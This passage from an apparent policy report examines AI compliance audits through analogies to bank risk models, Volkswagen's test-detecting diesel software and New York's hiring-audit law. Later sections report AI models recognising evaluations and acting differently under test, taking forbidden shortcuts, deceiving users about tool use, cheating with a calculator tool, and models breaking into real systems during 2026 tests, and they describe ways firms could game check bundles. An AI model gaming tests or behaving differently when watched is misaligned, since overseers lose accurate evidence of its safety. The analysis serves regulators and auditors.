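Automated compliance tools have a similar problem. Delve, a start-up from the Y Combinator accelerator, sells software that collects evidence and prepares companies for audits. Its main business was SOC 2, a report on a company's security controls that American business customers often demand. Its marketplace listing also offered ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

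In March 2026 an anonymous post accused Delve of faking compliance, citing an investigation by dissatisfied customers. As quoted by The American Bazaar, the post alleged that Delve fabricated evidence, including records of board meetings, tests and procedures that never took place. It also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for "certification mills" that approved reports without checking them, and that it skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant.

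Delve denied this. According to AIChief's *Delve accused of fake compliance deception*, the company said that, like other compliance platforms, it gives customers templates for documenting their procedures, and that "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence.'" It also said customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also use.

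In early April 2026 Y Combinator removed Delve from its company directory, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), which links the removal to a loss of trust after a further accusation, that Delve had resold another company's open-source software without credit. The removal therefore does not confirm the claims about audits. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), an article about another compliance company, still called the matter allegations. The charges against Delve should be read as unproven, since an anonymous post and a dropped membership are not findings by a court or a regulator.

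Part of the dispute is about when a template becomes evidence. A blank form for the minutes of a quarterly risk meeting helps a company that holds the meeting. The same form with the date, attendees and a decision already filled in is a false record if the meeting never happened. A neutral examiner could detect false minutes by comparing them with the attendees' calendars, or by looking for identical decisions in the files of unrelated companies. The examiner could also check whether the auditor wrote the conclusions before the evidence was complete.

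Whether or not the allegations against Delve are true, they point to a weakness in the rules. ISO/IEC 42006 governs certifiers, not companies that sell evidence-collecting software, so it does not directly restrict what the software may write into a client's file or which auditors its maker recommends. An auditor who depends on a platform for clients also has a reason to accept its evidence without many questions, even if the auditor is formally independent of every client.

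### What automation changes

Software makes some kinds of lying harder. An employee can falsely write that the team tested a chatbot against 200 attacks. If the release pipeline runs the attacks and stores each answer with the time and the system version, the employee would have to forge hundreds of plausible, consistent records. A digital signature can reveal whether anyone altered a record after it was signed, but not whether the record was true to begin with.

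After the experiment, Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits to include random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts. It approved the scheme in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff choose them. Many factories also have devices that send live readings of particulate emissions, so they can't hide their usual emissions by switching on their filters just before an announced visit.

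Live readings were useful partly because the regulator made factories pay for the emissions they showed. In Surat, researchers took 344 factories that were installing the devices and entered half of them in an emissions market. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with factories under the ordinary rules. Since the comparison group was also installing devices, the reduction probably came from the market and the measurements together, not from the measurements alone.

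The reliability of direct evidence also depends on who chooses what the software checks. TD Bank's monitoring software gave accurate results for the transactions it scanned, but the bank had excluded about 92% of transaction volume. An AI provider could likewise connect only its most compliant product to the compliance platform, or supply a test version that differs from the one customers use. Even an accurate result can mislead if the system behaves differently during testing, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests.

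The main new danger is scale. A dishonest audit team in Gujarat could falsify reports for 15 plants a year, but a platform with 1,000 clients could insert the same invented test result into 1,000 files in an afternoon without any client knowing. An honest mistake can spread in the same way, for example if a faulty connection records every missing log as a pass. Customers comparing several suppliers would see consistent reports and might find the agreement reassuring.

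Falsification on that scale is also easy to catch if someone independent repeats a few tests. In Gujarat before the reform, auditors reported about 85% of readings as passes, and 29% of all readings were false passes, so about a third of the reported passes were false. If a third of a platform's passes were false, an examiner who repeated the tests for ten randomly chosen passes would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false result. If only 1% were false, the chance would be less than 10%, and the examiner would need to repeat about 300 tests to have a 95% chance.

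Repeating a test costs far less for software than for a factory, since nobody has to visit the site to measure emissions. The examiner needs the exact version of the system, its settings and access to the test inputs. It must also run the test on its own machines, because if it uses the platform's dashboard, it has to rely on the platform for the result. Checking a human procedure takes longer, because someone has to ask the recruiters whether they actually reviewed the rejected CVs.

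A buyer who receives an automated compliance report can ask the supplier who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone outside the platform repeated any of the tests. If nobody repeated any, the report is the supplier's own statement in a standard format, even if an auditor signed it.

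## What happens when firms aim at the test

An independent examiner can confirm that a test result is genuine, but a genuine result may show only that the firm prepared well for the test. The sixth condition is that checks remain useful when firms are under pressure to pass. Gaming, which means improving a result without improving what it is supposed to measure, can happen in three ways. A firm can choose a favourable way of measuring, such as a lenient model or a low threshold. It can tune its product to conditions it knows the test will use. An AI system can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, whether or not anyone at the firm intended this.

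### Banks that estimated their own risk

Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers bear any. The required amount depends on how risky the bank's loans are. For example, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 of risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €4.

Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of setting the weights. Under the standard approach, a loan to a company without an external credit rating had a fixed weight of 100%. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a weight. The model-based approach had a sensible purpose, because a fixed weight requires as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky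 one and so pushes banks towards riskier borrowers. But it also let banks supply the number that set their own capital requirement. Paul and Nandy's threshold formula similarly bases an AI provider's requirement on the robustness the provider claims.

The table shows the effect on a single loan of €10 million, calculated using the Basel II formula with its standard assumption about losses and a maturity of 2.5 years.

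| How the bank sets the weight | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | 100% | €800,000 |
| Model, with a 0.38% chance of default | 61.2% | €490,000 |
| Model, with a 0.27% chance of default | 51.5% | €412,000 |

Lowering the estimated probability of default from 0.38% to 0.27% saves €78,000 of capital, although the borrower is just as likely to default as before. That capital would support about €1.9 million of similar lending.

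Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined whether German banks' estimates became less accurate once their capital requirements depended on them. They used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans.

The 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once because supervisors had to approve the models for each group of loans and lacked the staff to examine them all together. The change took years. In the meantime, a company could have one loan from a bank that had switched that group of loans and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital.

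For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Behn and colleagues calculate that the lower estimates cut required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, according to a 2016 version of the study by Behn and colleagues. That is a large gap when the median estimate was only 0.38%. If banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The gap appeared every year until the data ended in 2012, so bad luck in the recession cannot explain it. The same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting approval did not show this gap.

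The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the low estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. Banks that were short of capital, and so gained more from low estimates, reported lower figures than others for the same company. The estimates were also furthest off for companies that looked very safe, because the formula is steepest there and a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.

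A loan's estimate did not fall significantly when the loan moved to the new approach. The underestimation was worst in loans made after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the first year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. This could happen without any banker falsifying a number. For instance, a loan officer who has doubts about a borrower's management has less reason to enter them in the model if they would raise the bank's capital requirement.

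The banks that adopted the models then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Their new loans were at least as risky as those under the standard approach but needed much less capital. The study does not weigh this loss of safety against the benefits of the extra credit.

### A floor under the banks' own numbers

The next international standard, Basel III, lets banks keep using their models but limits how much capital they can save. Its output floor requires risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains the floor with an example from the Basel Committee. A bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard approach, so the full floor raises its figure to 101.5. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in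 2025 and 55% in 2026 to 72.5% in 2030.

| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's models | 76 | 6.08 |
| Floor at the EU's 2026 level | 77 | 6.16 |
| Floor at the full level | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Standard approach | 140 | 11.2 |

In 2026 the floor raises this bank's requirement by little more than 1%. At its full level it will raise it by a third.

Supervisors also tried to repair the models one by one. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models and recorded more than 5,000 findings, and the corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. Arnal and Lannoo argue that the floor is still necessary because large unexplained differences between banks remained. But in December 2026 a senior French regulator argued that the repairs had already dealt with the differences and that the EU should reform the floor (Alexander, 2026,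 *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Finnish and Dutch supervisors have resisted the French push (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). The European Commission has also consulted on whether to lower the floor from 72.5%.

Other countries are taking different routes. The UK published its final Basel 3 rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from 1 January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). US regulators proposed in March 2026 to drop most of banks' internal models, so a general floor would have little effect there.

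Firms still face pressure to pass when outsiders set the threshold. Banks now lobby for a lower floor instead of submitting lower estimates. But outsiders can notice and oppose lobbying over a published number more easily than a slightly optimistic model among the more than 100 that many banks use.

### The car that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is the best-known case of a product tuned to its test. It developed in six steps.

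1. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited how much nitrogen oxide, a gas that contributes to smog, a car could emit. It tested cars in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds.
2. Volkswagen fitted many of its diesels with a trap that collects the gas. When the trap is full, the car has to inject extra fuel to clean it, which reduces fuel economy and performance, as the American think tank AEI explains.
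3. Some of the engines could not meet the US limit without losing performance. According to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*, Volkswagen therefore installed a device to get around the laboratory test.
4. The device was software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.
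5. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it.
6. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. The company had evaded the standard for seven years.

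Volkswagen lost its chief executive over the scandal, and one US settlement cost it $14.7 billion. Coglianese and Nash point out in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that a similar case had come before it. In 1998 the EPA sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines, who agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest such settlement. Their engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes the allegation that after some time on the road, the engines' computers changed the fuel mix to make the truck more responsive. The EPA therefore knew long before 2015 that an engine could pass the laboratory test and still pollute on the road.

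Performance-based rules are usually valued mainly for the freedom they give firms. Coglianese and Nash point out that firms can also use this freedom to find cheaper ways to pass the test, even if this defeats the rule's purpose. They conclude that regulators should be less enthusiastic about such rules and should keep watching for these tactics for as long as the rules apply.

AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* notes that a car may emit more on the road than in the laboratory even if nobody cheated, for example because the driver accelerates harder or climbs steeper hills than the test requires. The extra emissions harm people's lungs either way, so a regulator has reason to measure the gap even where it cannot prove intent.

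### Testing on the road in Europe

The EU made this measurement compulsory, requiring new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments from September 2017 and all new cars to do so from September 2019. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, so no two tests are quite the same.

The problem went well beyond one company. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia tests, reported that modern diesel cars in Europe emitted on average about seven times the legal limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre when driven on the road.

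In the road test, the EU first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams, and later reduced this to 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams. A typical diesel from the 2014 study would have had to cut its emissions by 70% to pass the first version and by 80% to pass the second. In roadside measurements since then, diesels approved under the road test have emitted far less than earlier ones.

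Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since the scandal damaged diesel sales and several cities restricted older diesels. Emissions can still rise in conditions the road test excludes, such as extreme cold. But a manufacturer would find it much harder to write software that detects a road test in ordinary traffic than software that detects a laboratory test on rollers.

### Models that recognise a test

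Recent AI models often remark during a test that they may be under evaluation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that the models also speculate about what the test is for and occasionally change their behaviour. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

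*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

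A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may behave the same even if it does. Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, studied behaviour directly. They compared the decisions agents made in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, when the agents met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, so the scores made them look less safe than they were.

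Telling an agent that it was being tested did not significantly change its results. Telling it what the test measured improved them substantially, and misinforming it about the test's purpose made them substantially worse. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail for reasons that would not arise in real use.

A small experiment suggests that the error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, which peralice chose because it was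 likely to show a change. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a model's idea of the test's purpose matters most.

A compliance officer who sees only a score cannot tell whether the model would do better or worse with customers. Volkswagen's engineers knew that their cars recognised the emissions test because they had written the software, but an AI developer may sell a system that recognises its compliance test without knowing it does.

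Firms could compensate by monitoring systems more closely in use, often with a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

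### What this means for check bundles

In some respects, a bundle of automated checks is easier to game than a bank model or an emissions test. Its rules are often public, its test questions stay the same from one release to the next, and the firm can run it privately as often as it likes.

The simplest method is to choose the most favourable result. If a chatbot is slightly too weak for Paul and Nandy's robustness test and passes only about one run in five by luck, its team can raise the chance of a pass to about 70% by running the test five times and filing the best result. The team can get the same effect by using a scanner that misses more leaks or buying whichever bundle its product already passes.

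Tuning a chatbot to the test takes a little more work. Suppose 46 of 200 published attacks succeed, so the chatbot scores 77%. Engineers who teach it to refuse those 46 exact texts will raise the score to 100% by the next release, but an attacker who rewords the 200 attacks may still succeed 23% of the time. If the engineers instead find and remove the weakness that the 46 attacks share, the stored result is the same, but customers are safer.

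The test traffic of a bundle may come from a single account, arrive in one batch and mention invented customers. Ordinary software could detect any of these signs and give the test account a more cautious version of the product. Even without such software, a capable model may notice that the customers aren't real.

### Repairs and their costs

Each of the usual remedies stops some kinds of gaming and leaves others open.

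| Repair | What it hinders | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | Tuning to known questions | Systems that recognise any test | Somebody has to write new items constantly |
| Random timing | Preparing a special version for the day | Tuning to a fixed test | Staff and access at short notice |
| Outside thresholds | Choosing a convenient pass mark | Choosing a lenient way to measure | A poor fit for unusual products |
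| Field data | Tuning, and recognition of artificial tests | Choosing which data to collect | Privacy, and a product already in use |

Hidden tests work against the 46 memorised texts. A chatbot that really withstands 77% of attacks has less than one chance in 500 of withstanding 90 out of 100 new ones. But if an examiner sends the hidden attacks to a system on the provider's own servers, the provider can read them in its logs. The examiner then needs new attacks for the next round, or a copy of the system to test elsewhere. Secret tests also make it harder for an honest firm to learn why it failed and for outsiders to spot a bad question. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing the rule, the threshold and old test items while keeping the current items secret.

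Examiners can easily test software at random times by using whatever version customers have that day. Random timing would not have caught Volkswagen, whose cars were programmed to lower their emissions whenever they detected a laboratory test.

As banks complain, a single threshold set from outside can be too strict for a low-risk product and too lenient for a dangerous one. A threshold also doesn't help if firms can choose how to measure. AI authorities could copy the way bank regulators check for differences in measurement. For a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans and compared the results. According to Arnal and Lannoo, 22 of the banks would have stayed within one percentage point of a 10% capital ratio, while the outliers moved by as much as two points in either direction. An AI authority could send every bundle maker the same chatbot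 with known faults, and any bundle that passed it would be too lenient, whatever threshold it used.

Field data come closest to the European road test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI researchers tried to obtain such data before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in these replies, for example by deceiving the user about the tools it had used. After release, they compared their forecasts with what the model did in real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

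The replays correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests built from difficult prompts, the older method, got 7 of 13 right. During the replays, the models suspected they were being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

The forecasts were less reliable for small changes. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for a form of cheating with the calculator tool, which the researchers expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real system, which engineers may be able to reduce.

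A company with a new product has no earlier conversations to replay, and a company that has them must protect the customers who wrote them. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful forecasts, so an outside examiner could make rougher forecasts without the company's logs. This would work better for a general chatbot than for a hiring tool, because few employers publish their applicants' CVs.

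### Whether a test open to gaming still helps

Defenders of simple tests can argue that even a test that firms can game raises the minimum. Careless firms have to do something to pass, and for many of them a real improvement is cheaper than a trick. AEI makes a version of this point about diesels, but it is too generous to the industry in claiming that other manufacturers' emission controls worked as well on the road as in the laboratory. US authorities later accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of using undisclosed emissions software, and both paid to settle. Still, one of the three cars in the West Virginia tests mostly met the limit on the road, and no car would have needed a nitrogen oxide trap without a test.

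The argument fails when the test replaces a stricter rule, as happened in the bank case. Germany's model-based rules replaced a cruder rule that was much harder to game, because banks could not change its fixed risk weight of 100%. The large banks ended up with less capital behind loans that were at least as risky, and they took business from banks that stayed under the old rule. A test that firms can game can therefore lower the minimum, and it can reward the firms that are best at gaming it.

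The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so most AI providers that buy a check bundle today are not giving up a stricter test. A fixed public test probably helps them, because a team that has never tried 200 known attacks on its chatbot will usually learn something from the first run. It will learn less from each later run on the same 200. The risk grows when others become less careful because of a pass, for instance when an employer skips its own trial of a hiring tool or an authority inspects certified providers less often.

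An employer can protect itself at modest cost by asking for two scores, one on the published test and one on items the provider has never seen. If the first is much higher than the second, the provider has probably tuned its product to the test.

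## What AI rules and certificates have shown so far

Much of the direct evidence on AI testing rules comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers to get an outside test of their hiring software and publish the result. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

The law applies to software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the software. These duties apply only if the software carries enough weight in the decision, for example because the employer relies on its output alone or uses it to overrule a person. The employer judges for itself whether the software carries that much weight.

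### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software advances, then divides it by the highest share among the groups to get that group's impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and the software advances 80 men and 45 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The software in this example would reach 0.8 if it advanced 48 women. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it. A spokesperson for the city's enforcement agency confirmed to Axios (*NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps*, 2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although anti-discrimination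 laws still apply.

Some auditors announce a pass anyway. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. One auditor declared that tools "passed" its standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from many jobs and companies. Pooling can hide a bad result, as in this made-up case.

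| | Group A: applied, advanced | Group B: applied, advanced | Ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100, 60 | 100, 40 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 300, 150 | 300, 150 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 400, 210 | 400, 190 | 0.90 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in about 4 million real applications that the company pymetrics had screened with software that scores applicants on short online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Of the individual jobs with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

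pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models, so this is not the record of a careless vendor. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that the true amount of adverse impact is higher. Their data end in December 2022, before the law took effect, so they cannot show what it changed. They do show that an audit done in a way the city allows could give a clean result to software that disadvantages Black applicants in about one job in ten.

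An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the software rejects the same people everywhere they apply. Among people who applied to ten positions, it rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict, yet each employer's audit could still look acceptable.

### Missing applicants and invented ones

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. They calculated how far this could change the ratios. Suppose the software advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.90 (45% divided by 50%). If another 25 applicants, whose sex nobody recorded, were all women the software rejected, the women's rate falls to 36% and their ratio to 0.72. If they were all women it advanced, the ratio rises to 1.12.

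Under these worst-case assumptions, 70% of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

The law allows audits to use test data instead of data from real applicants when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the resulting ratio contained no information about the software.

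### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs carries too little weight to count. Some may have sent their notices by e-mail, or posted audits that the researchers could not find. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this null compliance, because outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. A regulator that counted published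 audits would face the same problem.

The published audits in the first study looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results can both be right, since reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios on average, and a few low ratios can be spread over many reports.

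Employers may also have withheld bad results. *Null Compliance* reports that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. In this case, the law itself gives firms a reason for policy-practice decoupling. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

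### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city depended on complaints, but when the auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

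The most useful finding for automated checks is that city officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Some of the 17 may not turn out to be violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences in judgment. The officials had a workbook for this task and had not used it. A simple program that checked whether each summary contained the required items would probably have caught some of what they missed, but it could not have detected that an employer had posted nothing because it had decided the law did not apply to it.

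The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes an agency with a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

### Whether hiring changed

None of this research shows that Local Law 144 changed who gets hired. *Null Compliance* states that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether discrimination has gone up or down. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to more than half of the first-year audit reports they had located, but the auditors had often chosen their data differently from one year to the next.

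The law may have changed which hiring tools some employers use. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some avoided AI tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the recruiters who took over treated them, and no law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for recruiters.

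Researchers could measure the effect of New York's law with a method that Bommasani and colleagues describe. In an earlier study, a team sent some 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021 and counted the callbacks. Repeating this with enough jobs in New York and in similar cities without such a law could show whether callback gaps between groups narrowed more in New York. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

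### What managers say they would do

A survey experiment tested how managers react when they learn about AI rules. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* summarises the 2022 paper by Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb, who randomly showed managers one of four texts and compared their answers with those of a control group. The texts covered a possible general AI law, rules from the agency responsible for the manager's industry, existing law such as liability for accidents, and data privacy law.

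All four texts led managers to rate AI safety as more important, and none made them care more about job losses. All four also reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to adopt AI, which averaged about 3.4. The drop was greater in smaller firms. When managers divided an imaginary AI budget, three of the texts led them to put two to three percentage points more into planning AI strategy, mostly by putting less into training staff and buying AI products. Managers planned to hire more managers, but not more technical workers.

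These results come from a questionnaire, as the researchers acknowledge. A manager can rate safety as "very important" without committing to anything, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. This is less of a concern for the drop in adoption, which few people would report to make a good impression. But a manager who plans for two AI projects in a survey may approve five when competitors do.

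The budget answers could be interpreted in two opposite ways. A company that spends more on strategy may think harder about which uses of AI are safe, or it may pay more people to write policies while fewer employees learn to spot the software's mistakes. The texts also described laws, not tests or certificates, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a bundle of checks changes a manager's behaviour.

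### What a pass can earn in court

Lawmakers can reward firms for following a framework by protecting them from liability. Texas does this in its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, but the protection is narrow. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through testing or feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the agency's main framework, or with another recognised AI risk management framework.

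The framework therefore matters on only one of these routes. A company that finds the fault by attacking its own system is protected even if it follows no framework. The code also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework, unless the state shows otherwise. The code does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company would have to argue that this management system standard is a recognised risk management framework, which seems plausible but is not certain.

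The listed defences do not require a company to repair the faults it found. A separate rule gives every company 60 days to repair a fault after a warning from the attorney general, who cannot sue if the company does so in time and documents the repair. A company with no cure or defence faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

Another part of the law makes the defence less useful for a hiring tool. Texas forbids AI that a company develops or uses with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone, such as an impact ratio of 0.5, do not prove intent. A company usually knows its own intentions without an internal review, so the defence would mainly help where a team had acted without its managers' knowledge. Texas cities cannot pass an audit law like New York's, because the state law overrides local rules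 on the use of AI.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before the act's duties took effect. The act would have given a defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining duties as mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

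A certificate for a management system proves little about duties like these. Software could check that every rejected applicant received a notice, which would be simple and useful, but a certifier who samples a company's procedures might miss a group of applicants who got none. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that many likely users of the technology are exempt.

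### Whether firms should get this protection

New York provides the best argument for legal rewards, because an employer that publishes a bad ratio takes on a legal risk that a less careful employer avoids. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that firms in this position will avoid looking for problems. Protecting firms that find and report their own faults would weaken this incentive and give small companies a clearer idea of what regulators expect.

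One objection to giving companies a legal defence for compliance is that it moves the cost of an error from the company to the person harmed. A rejected job applicant is no better off because the employer had a good review process. NIST's framework also sets no thresholds, so a court deciding whether a company "substantially complies" may have little to look at beyond the company's own files. The studies of ISO 14001 suggest that a defence based on a certificate would protect facilities that implemented the standard poorly as fully as those that implemented it well.

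Both sides could accept a rule that protects a company for finding a fault, fixing it by a deadline and telling the people affected, rather than for completing paperwork. Colorado's abandoned defence came closer to this than the Texas one because it required companies to fix the fault. The Texas law is less than a year old, and nobody has measured whether its defence makes companies search harder for faults or only file more paperwork.

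### Certificates and the incidents of 2026

In 2026 four leading AI companies admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered companies' systems during tests. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

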